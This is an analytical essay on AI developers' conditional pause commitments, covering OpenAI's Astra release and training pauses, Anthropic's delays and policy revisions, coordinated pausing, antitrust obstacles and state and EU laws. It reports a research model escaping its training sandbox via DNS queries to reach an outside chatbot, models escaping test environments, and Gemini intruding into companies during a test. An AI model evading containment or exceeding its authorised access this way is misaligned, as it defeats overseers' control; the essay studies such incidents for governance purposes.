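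The process took 27 days, from 7 August to 3 September. The framework deserves some credit for OpenAI's work in that time, because it gave the company a reason to treat an uncertain finding as serious and to protect the model before release. It had much less influence on how the process ended, because it set no numerical threshold for "sufficiently minimize" and so left OpenAI free to decide that four weeks of work had been enough.

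OpenAI expected its safeguards to interfere with some legitimate work, including defensive security and long tasks unrelated to hacking. It was willing to accept this so that it could release the model sooner.

### OpenAI's second pause

OpenAI's new procedures failed during an incident within weeks of the release. In September, a research model found a gap in the internet restrictions on its training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. The Insider reports that it did this through DNS queries, which computers normally use to look up web addresses.

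OpenAI's monitoring system detected the behaviour and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued, which led to what OpenAI called "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

If this alert fell under the 30-minute limit OpenAI announced in August, staff missed the deadline by about two hours. A precise time limit was not enough, because the people on duty were unsure what the automatic system had already decided.

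OpenAI paused some training, testing and other use of its most capable models with tools from 20 September to 1 October. On 28 September, it also called off the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It resumed frontier training without live internet access and built Control Room so that it could stop a job centrally.

Like the first pause, this one followed an accident, and OpenAI's capability thresholds did not directly trigger it. The September model didn't have to be especially capable to get out, because someone had left a gap in the restrictions. OpenAI had already concluded in August that it needed to go beyond its Preparedness Framework, and the second incident strengthened the case for doing so.

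### Anthropic's delay of its next model

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would postpone its next pretraining run. Amodei said the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story. Anthropic did not cite an incident or a test result. Amodei also did not present the delay as a requirement of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in which Anthropic promises a delay only when it has a highly capable model and a clear lead over its competitors.

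Anthropic delayed the run by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). In early September, Fortune (2026) had already mentioned recent training pauses at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

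Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is using the six weeks to move more than 100 additional employees, including some of its senior technical leaders, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. The company has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Before adopting major new training methods, it also plans to check whether they would make models harder to monitor.

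At the same time, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN story published by Scripps News, reports that Amodei called the setbacks in launching models "costly delays". This pause is closer to a conditional commitment than the training delay is, because it depends on a particular safeguard. But Anthropic decides when the filters are good enough, and customers already had its latest products, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it had released three weeks earlier.

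Tech Trenches is sceptical of the announcement but supplies some evidence that the training delay is real. Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus for its share sale, filed on 26 October, that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect its weights. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The filing also shows that Anthropic made the decision at least five weeks before presenting it to the public as a safety measure.

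How much the delay helps depends on its purpose. Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 6 per cent of its length, although he thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic has delayed one training run but not its research. Staff can keep improving algorithms and existing models in the meantime, and the later run can benefit from what they learn.

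Anthropic's other new rule, a 14-day wait before it uses a frontier model for capabilities research, may have a larger effect. Lifland's group estimates that if Anthropic followed this rule throughout the period of fastest progress, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The wait would apply to every new frontier model and slow the use of AI to build better AI, which the forecasters expect to drive much of the progress.

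Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers even Amodei's proposals hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. In his view, Amodei's proposals would slow the car to 85, when the only sensible thing to do is stop.

A delay of two or three days gives almost no benefit to anyone who mainly wants more time before dangerous AI arrives. Amodei's stated aim was narrower: he wanted the next model to be better protected and better aligned when it arrived. Six weeks of work by a hundred more people could help with that even if the arrival date hardly changes. The fixes Anthropic makes by January will be better evidence of whether the work helped than the length of the delay.

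### Releases with late or incomplete safety reports

Developers have also released models before they had finished testing them or before outsiders could read the results. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a model card, its first safety document for that model, about three weeks later. A Google executive told TechCrunch that the launch was experimental, that the company had already tested and red-teamed the model, and that documentation would follow when the model became generally available. If so, Google did base its decision to release on tests, but until the card appeared, members of the public using the model had only Google's assurance about what the tests had found.

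OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the following month without a system card, the report that normally describes a model's safety tests. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 did not need one because it was not a frontier model. This exemption would be reasonable for a model clearly weaker than one with a published report. But the developer decides which models count as frontier models, so it can avoid the duty to report by classifying a model as non-frontier.

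Anthropic published its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 late, on 10 February 2026, five days after releasing the model. It had promised such a report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, because it was finding it harder to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic maintained that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, in which case its policy did not require the report. Still, outsiders could not use the report to object before the release.

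OpenAI published a long system card on the day it released Astra, but it had decided that the safeguards were sufficient before parts of the testing and reporting were finished. It announced that conclusion on 1 September, while a new round of red-teaming was under way. By 3 September it reported that it had carried out new rounds, which left very little time to act on anything they found. It had a team on call around the clock to investigate and fix problems that appeared later.

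OpenAI then revised the system card several times. On 9 September it clarified which alignment tests it had built after training the model, and how the test with the neighbouring systems related to that training. It also added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings, an important qualification to a result it had used eight days earlier to justify the release. On 22 September it corrected scores on a set of health questions because it had configured the test wrongly. OpenAI recorded these changes and their dates in a public log.

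Companies have also been slow to report accidents during testing. According to KTVU, Google disclosed on 18 September 2026, only after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a cybersecurity test in May. Google said the model had guessed passwords in one case and found passwords and other credentials in a public repository in the other two, but this does not explain why the disclosure took four months. Anthropic, by contrast, reviewed 141,000 of its own test runs after the Hugging Face incident and reported three similar intrusions on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement.

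### The cases compared

Written thresholds had the most influence on companies that already had safeguards to switch on or could build them within weeks. The longest delay, four months for Mythos, came from a decision that no threshold required.

| Case | What the tests showed | What the policy required | What the developer did | Time | Policy or discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule out significant help with weapons | ASL-3 security and deployment safeguards | Released the model with ASL-3 safeguards | No announced delay; plan published seven months earlier | Mostly policy |
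| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | Nothing specific to hacking | Limited access to about 40 to 50 organisations under Project Glasswing | February to June | Discretion |
| Astra, August–September 2026 | OpenAI could not rule out Critical hacking ability, then confirmed it | Safeguards during development and before release | Paused work that did not meet new security rules; added monitoring; limited advanced hacking functions | 27 days from first finding to release | Policy for the response; discretion over when it was enough |
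| OpenAI's training pauses, 2026 | Models escaped from test and training environments | No capability threshold applied | Paused some training and other work twice; tightened isolation | Two weeks, then 11 days | Discretion, after accidents |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | Anthropic cited no test result or incident | Anthropic did not cite a requirement | Delayed pretraining; paused general release of new frontier models | At least six weeks for training; release pause has no fixed end | Discretion |

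## Competitors, escape clauses and coordinated pauses

While Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in 2026, its competitors kept working, and by Amodei's account the company gave up a significant part of its lead. Any developer that stops after a bad test result risks the same loss. The safety benefit to the public depends largely on what other developers do in the meantime, which gives the developer that stopped a good excuse to resume.

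### Why it is hard to stop alone

Suppose developers A and B are equally advanced, and both learn from tests that their next models will be dangerous. Each can continue, or pause until its safeguards are ready. The invented scores below show how good each outcome is for A (first number) and B (second number), counting profits and the risk of a disaster that would hurt them both.

| | B pauses | B continues |
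|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both developers prefer a joint pause, where each scores 3, to a race, where each scores 1. But A scores higher by continuing whatever B does, getting 4 instead of 3 if B pauses and 1 instead of 0 if B continues. B faces the same choice, so both continue and score 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It can arise even when both companies are cautious, because a company that pauses alone loses business and is still exposed to the risks of the other's dangerous model.

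In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) attributes this to the fact that no laboratory could be confident the others would follow.

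Verification can change the result. Suppose each developer can check on the other and will resume work as soon as it catches the other cheating. By secretly continuing, A scores 4 if B never notices and 1 if B does. If the chance of detection is *d*, A can expect 4(1 − *d*) + *d*, or 4 − 3*d*, which is less than the 3 it gets from an honest pause when *d* is above one third. So fairly poor monitoring could sustain a pause, provided it catches a cheater before the cheater has built up much of a lead. But it could not start a pause, because A still does better by continuing if it expects B to continue openly.

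A large lead also changes the result. If A is a year ahead and needs three months to finish its safeguards, B cannot overtake it in that time. A loses some income but keeps its position and avoids adding a dangerous model of its own, so pausing alone might be worth 2 to it instead of 0. Racing is worth only 1, so A should pause if it expects B to continue. This argument no longer applies once A loses its lead.

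Holden Karnofsky doubts that the real situation looks like the table. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0 of its policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that some companies not far behind the frontier would see a competitor's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning, and that he doesn't think of the race as a coordination problem. He seems to mean that these companies would not want a joint pause either. If B rated a joint pause at 0.5, because it would rather take its chances in a race, it would refuse the deal however good the monitoring was. Better verification helps companies that want to stop but don't trust each other, whereas a company that doesn't want to stop would have to be compelled somehow.

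### How the exceptions grew

A developer can allow for its rivals by writing an exception into its promise. METR included one in its 2023 proposal, which Karnofsky reproduces. Under this exception, a developer could continue scaling if it believed that other companies' scaling posed unacceptably high risks and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, board and the authorities that it was using the exception and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

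Anthropic began with a stricter rule, measuring each model's risk against a baseline that left out other advanced AI systems. Its 2023 policy allowed a model to move down a safety level if society's defences improved or if dangerous information became easier to find, but not if the information came from another company's language model. Anthropic wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom" in which each company used the others as an excuse. Williams and Freund found one narrow exception, for an "extreme emergency". Anthropic's example was a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, in a situation where AI could help to stop it.

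Anthropic widened the exception in version 2, released in October 2024. It could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. If it did so, it would invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. An ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards could therefore trigger an exception that had previously required something close to a malicious actor. Anthropic put this in a footnote, and many readers instead remembered the document's opening, which still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

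OpenAI added its own exception in April 2025. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025) states that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

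OpenAI's last condition is a marginal-risk argument, which gets easier to satisfy as the industry gets more dangerous. A company that relies on such a clause must also judge how good its rival's safeguards are, usually from outside and with a commercial interest in finding them poor. Anthropic concedes in version 3.0 that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. An independent finding, like the British and American institutes' report on Kimi K3, would be much better grounds for using an exception than the company's own impression of its rival.

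### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge

In version 3.0, in February 2026, Anthropic made a lower standard its default. According to Williams and Freund, the company used to start from a high standard that it might lower if competitors did not match it, but now promises to go above the lower one only if competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

One reason was that Anthropic expected to fail. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that within about two years its models would be capable enough to require protection against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. The research organisation RAND says the highest security standard on its own scale is "currently not possible" and thinks developers will probably need help from national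 security agencies to reach it. Anthropic could have kept the pledge by defining the higher levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but thought this would defeat the purpose.

Karnofsky also argues that thresholds distort the tests when crossing them would hurt the company. If Anthropic had declared that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would have required a damaging pause. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think this led the company to make unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

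An example with invented figures shows how strong the incentive to choose a weaker test could be. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a new model has a dangerous ability, which a quick test would detect 40 per cent of the time and a thorough test 80 per cent. Choosing the thorough test then raises the chance of a bad result from 20 to 40 per cent. If a bad result means a pause that costs the company $5 billion, the thorough test adds $1 billion to its expected costs. If it means switching on filters for $50 million, the thorough test adds only $10 million. Karnofsky was worried about cases like the pause. The filters case resembles ASL-3, where Anthropic was willing to treat an unclear result as a bad one.

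This is a good argument against letting a company choose a test when the result could have serious consequences for it. It is a weaker argument against the consequences themselves, since the company could let someone who wouldn't bear them choose the test. Anthropic mostly removed the consequences, although it has also moved towards outside review.

Finally, Karnofsky doubts that a lone pause would persuade anyone. More than nine months after Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, and despite a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the biological risk was either low or high. A company that stopped its work on evidence like this would look "deluded and over-alarmist", he writes, and competitors would probably find it easier to recruit and raise money. He adds that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw. He can imagine circumstances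 that would justify pausing alone, but he doubts that anyone can define them well enough in advance to make a promise. He has listed some in a private document, which may guide his advice but doesn't let outsiders hold Anthropic to it.

The promises that remain in version 3.0 roughly follow the payoff table. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, it will match their overall protection, delaying if necessary. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any single safeguard that a competitor has clearly done better, if Anthropic could copy it at similar cost, though it won't necessarily delay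 to do so.

The first two promises depend on the "highly capable" threshold, so Anthropic still has a reason not to declare that a model has crossed it. It revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July wording, a model does not qualify if AI tools only keep overall progress steady while other sources of progress slow down, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without the tools. Anthropic says it wants to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and has found this hard to define. That is believable, but the company is redefining the main threshold that could still oblige it to stop.

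### Objections and replies

Williams and Freund, who published their assessment with GovAI, disliked the change at first but later came to largely support it. They were mainly concerned that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old pledge, such a release would have attracted scrutiny from the public and possibly regulators, and a pause would have been a credible sign of danger. They don't expect the same reaction to a Risk Report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies the release. They also worry that companies that copied Anthropic's first policy will copy its retreat from the pledge but not its new reporting.

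Williams and Freund changed their minds after considering the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, or kept it and used the escape clause, which would have rewarded the company for arguing that its marginal risk was small. They thought an open retreat was better than either, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. But they argue that if the problem really is one of collective action, Anthropic should be lobbying more actively for stronger regulation than it has. They also suggest promises it could keep whatever its rivals do, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for every model above a certain capability.

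Karnofsky responds to the fear of a race to the bottom by arguing that a company that made the pledge for appearances would have dropped it anyway once it became expensive. He would rather regulators knew this, and he thinks they will be right if they conclude that safety can't be left to the companies.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz makes a different complaint. He thinks Anthropic broke a promise that people had relied on and should be trusted less as a result, though he accepts that it may have been right to change course and credits it for saying so before it had to. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, had rebuked a critic for doubting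 that the conditions for a pause were clear.

Hubinger replies that he was describing where the lines were and never claimed that Anthropic wouldn't move them. His colleague Sam Bowman says the company misjudged how policy and coordination would develop, and is now working out which firm commitments have the most effect. Habryka responds that "it's not a firm commitment if you are just playing around with different commitments." In the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, another critic objects that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards, not to remove the if-then structure. Karnofsky answers that he would never have agreed to a policy in which only the details could change.

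The text of the policy supports Anthropic's defenders, since the company always reserved the right to revise it. But the complaint about trust matters for a joint pause. In the payoff table, B will pause only if it believes that A will too, and B has less reason to believe A's promise once A has withdrawn a similar one. Mowshowitz promised to admit in public that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost. The company's later delays count in its favour, though a six-week delay to one training run probably does not meet his condition.

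The criticism spread beyond specialists in November 2026. The Next Web reported that the Center for AI Safety had organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the dropped pledge. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Anthropic announced its training delay twelve days later, but had decided on it before the statement appeared.

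### A joint pause triggered by a failed test

If the trouble with a pause is that only one company stops, an obvious remedy is for all of them to stop together. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme for this at about the time Anthropic published its first policy. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
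2. Whenever a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, and does the same with similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on their own similar models.
4. During the pause, the developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and builds safeguards. Other developers take corresponding measures where appropriate.
5. Developers resume work only when they reach a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the threshold that stopped them.

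Besides pausing training, developers would restrict access to similar models that customers were already using and stop publishing related research. Because nobody can restrict access to published weights, participants would have to stop releasing open-weight frontier models altogether.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in who can make a developer comply:

| Version | Who runs the tests | What makes developers pause | Who decides when to resume |
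|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, outsiders or both | Public pressure | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | Outside auditor | A contract with financial penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all participants | Each developer's contract with the auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | Outside auditor | A regulator that can investigate and fine | The regulator |

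Alaga and Schuett consider voluntary pausing a stopgap, since public pressure fades and a single company that carries on might be enough to cause severe harm. Under a contract, a developer with a very profitable model could break the agreement and pay the penalty. They think a mutual auditor best balances effectiveness with what developers might accept, because one organisation would apply the same tests and thresholds to everyone, but developers would have to let it halt work worth millions or billions of dollars. They want governments to make pausing compulsory eventually, but warn that legislation takes time and that companies may lobby to weaken it.

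In August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical and restricted work on it, but its competitors were free to continue. Under coordinated pausing, they would have had to stop work on similar models too. Alaga and Schuett don't define "similar", and suggest only that it might refer to a model's design, size, data or computation. Anthropic had ended its hold on Mythos, another exceptional hacking model, in June. Without a definition, it is unclear whether Anthropic would have had to withdraw Mythos again in August.

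Each test also matters more under this scheme, because one bad result could stop the whole industry. Developers would have equally strong reasons to help each other build safer models and to train their own models to pass the tests. Alaga and Schuett suggest secret test questions, partly undisclosed methods and long evaluations with human testers at several stages. Some companies might want a model to fail. A leader could dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its competitors, and a company that had fallen behind could use a pause to catch up. Open testing and whistleblower protection would make such abuse riskier, though openness is hard to combine with secret questions.

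A pause might achieve little if developers kept improving their algorithms and then applied all the improvements at once when it ended. Lifland made a similar point about Anthropic's six-week training delay. Alaga and Schuett want a pause to slow capabilities research as well as deployment. This is difficult because some safety techniques also make models more capable, so they propose limiting the data and computation that safety researchers can use during a pause.

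They were not very worried that a pause would let China catch up. They expected pauses to be short, American export controls to keep advanced chips scarce in China, and Chinese companies to have less incentive to build frontier language models because they feared their government's reaction. The last reason is much less convincing now, because by 2026 Moonshot was releasing models capable enough for the American and British governments to test them for hacking ability. A pause among American companies alone would now have to be short or start when they had a comfortable lead.

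### Anthropic's case for a verifiable pause

In June 2026, four months after it dropped its own pledge, Anthropic argued that the world should have the option of a joint slowdown or pause. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) connects this proposal to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. Anthropic did not think this had happened yet, but Claude was already writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its codebase. The company feared that small flaws in a model's aims could compound as models built their successors, until people lost control of the models.

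Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. This is a new kind of conditional commitment because it depends on competitors' actions rather than test results. The word "expect" also makes it weaker than "will" would. Anthropic wanted several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with agreement on what would start the pause, what would end it and who would settle disputes. It argued that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without producing any wider deliberation.

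Anthropic acknowledged that verification would be hard. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and the equipment has many ordinary uses. The temptation to cheat is also enormous, because a company that continued in secret might take the lead. In the earlier example, undetected cheating was worth 4, and a one-in-three chance of detection was enough to deter it. If undetected cheating were worth 10, the chance of detection would have to exceed 78 per cent. Countries have verified arms treaties, such as the one on intermediate-range missiles, but Anthropic pointed out that the infrastructure and trust took decades to build.

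The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) cites the group's own research disputing that self-improving software will lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. If that research is right, a general pause would give up a good deal of progress for little safety. The objection is weaker against Alaga and Schuett's scheme, because a model that helps people make biological weapons is dangerous whether or not it can improve itself.

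### When a joint pause might be illegal

Companies might not be legally allowed to agree on a pause, even if they could verify it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without considering the justification. A joint pause looks a lot like an agreement to limit output, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop or sell products.

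Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, applies this to Alaga and Schuett's versions. Voluntary pausing raises little concern, because each company decides alone and there is no agreement to prosecute. A pausing contract carries the most legal risk. Alaga and Schuett had imagined that separate contracts with a third party would avoid the problem, though they stressed that they weren't antitrust experts. Felstead finds a mutual auditor easier to defend than a direct contract but still risky, because one company's failed test would reduce another company's output. He also points out that a pause needs firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties to work, but a plaintiff would use those same features to prove that an illegal agreement existed.

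A safety defence might not succeed even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from them. But a company's lawyers must also consider years of litigation, triple damages, class actions, and state attorneys general who can sue even if the federal government does not. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union raises a similar problem.

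Developers soon faced such a lawsuit without signing a pausing agreement. According to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. By Felstead's account of the law, the subscribers would have to prove that an agreement existed. Similar public statements seem to be weak evidence of one. The suit could still make executives more careful about what they say to and about each other on safety.

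Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks. OpenAI's Altman said that safety work doesn't need to wait for one. That is true of work a company can do alone, such as improving its own filters or pausing its own training, but it doesn't apply to a binding joint pause.

Felstead opposes a general exemption for AI companies, which could use it as cover for ordinary collusion. He would start with guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which have opened a public inquiry into collaboration between competitors. They could specify when a pause triggered by a safety test would be judged under the rule of reason instead of being condemned automatically. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November also opposed a formal exemption and welcomed guidance. Guidance would reassure developers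 about federal enforcement, but state attorneys general could still sue.

A federal statute requiring every frontier developer to stop at specified capability thresholds would go further. It would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but also the least likely in the near term.

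## Laws and bills that make release depend on test results

No American statute yet requires frontier developers to stop at specified capability thresholds. Weaker laws can require a developer to publish a safety policy, follow it, test its models, or let the government examine them before release. The strictest rule would require the developer to withhold a model that fails testing. Most of the law in force in December 2026 only requires companies to publish a policy and follow it.

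### California's SB 53

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. The text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. The main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework that describes how it sets capability thresholds, assesses models against them, adds safeguards, and uses the results to decide whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house. With each new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

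Legislators left the thresholds, tests and safeguards to the companies, and SB 53 doesn't forbid a release after a bad result. But it does require large developers to follow their own frameworks, so any conditional commitment in a framework becomes a legal duty. The state Attorney General can sue a large developer that breaks its framework for up to $1 million per violation. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designates as its framework under SB 53, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels. If OpenAI knowingly released such a model, California could seek a fine.

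A company can reduce this exposure by promising less in the framework that SB 53 requires it to publish. OpenAI keeps its Preparedness Framework separate from that document and uses it partly for practices that go beyond legal requirements. Breaking a promise in the Preparedness Framework probably wouldn't violate SB 53 by itself, although a materially false statement about how OpenAI manages catastrophic risk would. A developer can also change its SB 53 framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore withdraw a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, without the state's permission.

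The fine is also small. A company with just enough revenue to count as a large developer takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. A public lawsuit would probably worry such a company more than the fine.

SB 53 does well to rule out the common excuse that a model's help with a weapon doesn't matter because a rival's model gives the same help. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in much the same form, but only if they can get it from a source other than an AI foundation model.

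SB 53 is deliberately less strict than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 and which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as much narrower and "very light-touch". *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, defends this approach. It argues that rules written too early may entrench the wrong policy, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 lets the companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own protections, and requires them to disclose evidence that legislators can use later. The report also accepts that SB 53 should not be the final policy.

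Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires an annual independent audit of whether companies follow their own policies. A company with a weak policy can therefore pass by following it. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the act as the first state law to require an annual independent audit. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits don't start until 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Only the state's Attorney General can enforce it, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

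### New York's release ban

New York's legislature went further in June 2025, passing the first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Under the text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a large developer could not deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from serious crimes that a model committed largely on its own. The Attorney General could seek $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and could ask a court to order the developer to stop.

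The ban didn't refer to any particular test result, so a judge would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable. Such a ban can reward developers for not testing, because a company that never tests a model has no alarming results for a prosecutor to find. New York's legislators limited this incentive by requiring the developer to have a written protocol before deployment that described in detail how it would test for an unreasonable risk, and to keep records that would let outsiders repeat the tests. A company would have had trouble calling a risk reasonable if its records showed that a model gave novices real help with a pathogen and it had released the model without effective safeguards.

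Industry groups objected. In IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, the AI Alliance argued that developers can't foresee every harm and that the law would hold back open-source development. It also predicted that companies would not offer advanced models in New York. That would have deprived New Yorkers of useful products without protecting them much, since a pathogen that someone made with a model's help in New Jersey could easily spread to New York.

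Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but had already agreed with legislators to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Her objection was fair, because a developer couldn't know in advance what a judge would find unreasonable. Legislators could have specified tests and thresholds, but instead they removed the ban and brought the law into line with California's.

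Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). She had signed the original act on 19 December 2025, and it was due to take effect 90 days later, so the ban seems to have been in force for about a week.

The New York State Assembly's text of the amendment, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. New York will therefore still make release conditional, but on the filing of a form that lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. A developer that fails to file it can be fined $1,000 a day.

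### The European rule on acceptable risk

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing (red-teaming), and to assess and mitigate the risks. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. It doesn't specify a test result at which the provider has to stop.

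A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills part of this gap. Companies can sign it as a way of showing that they comply with the Act, and those that don't sign must show it by other means. Its rule on accepting risk works like this:

1. The company defines measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based mainly on what a model can do. At least one must be a tier that the model hasn't reached. The company also explains how it will use the tiers to decide what is acceptable.
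2. It assesses the model against these criteria and leaves a safety margin for error.
3. It goes ahead with development, release or use only if it finds the risks acceptable.
4. If they are unacceptable, or soon will be, it has to reduce them before proceeding. It can add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model, or withdraw one that is already on the market. Then it assesses the risks again.

This is close to the promise that sixteen companies made in Seoul, except that a regulator can enforce it. It applies to training as well as release, and a company that can't bring the risk down has to stop. Its main weakness is that each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. The Commission can challenge poor criteria, but it has to dispute the company's reasoning because there is no fixed limit to enforce.

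The *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes how OpenAI follows the Code. It defines three tiers for hacking and three for chemical and biological weapons. It describes most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory, and it has none for harmful manipulation because OpenAI is still working out how to assess that risk. OpenAI has promised not to deploy a model whose manipulation risk is unacceptable, but outsiders can't tell what level that would be. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release deals with manipulation better than testing before it. That may be right, but it means the release condition requires almost nothing on manipulation.

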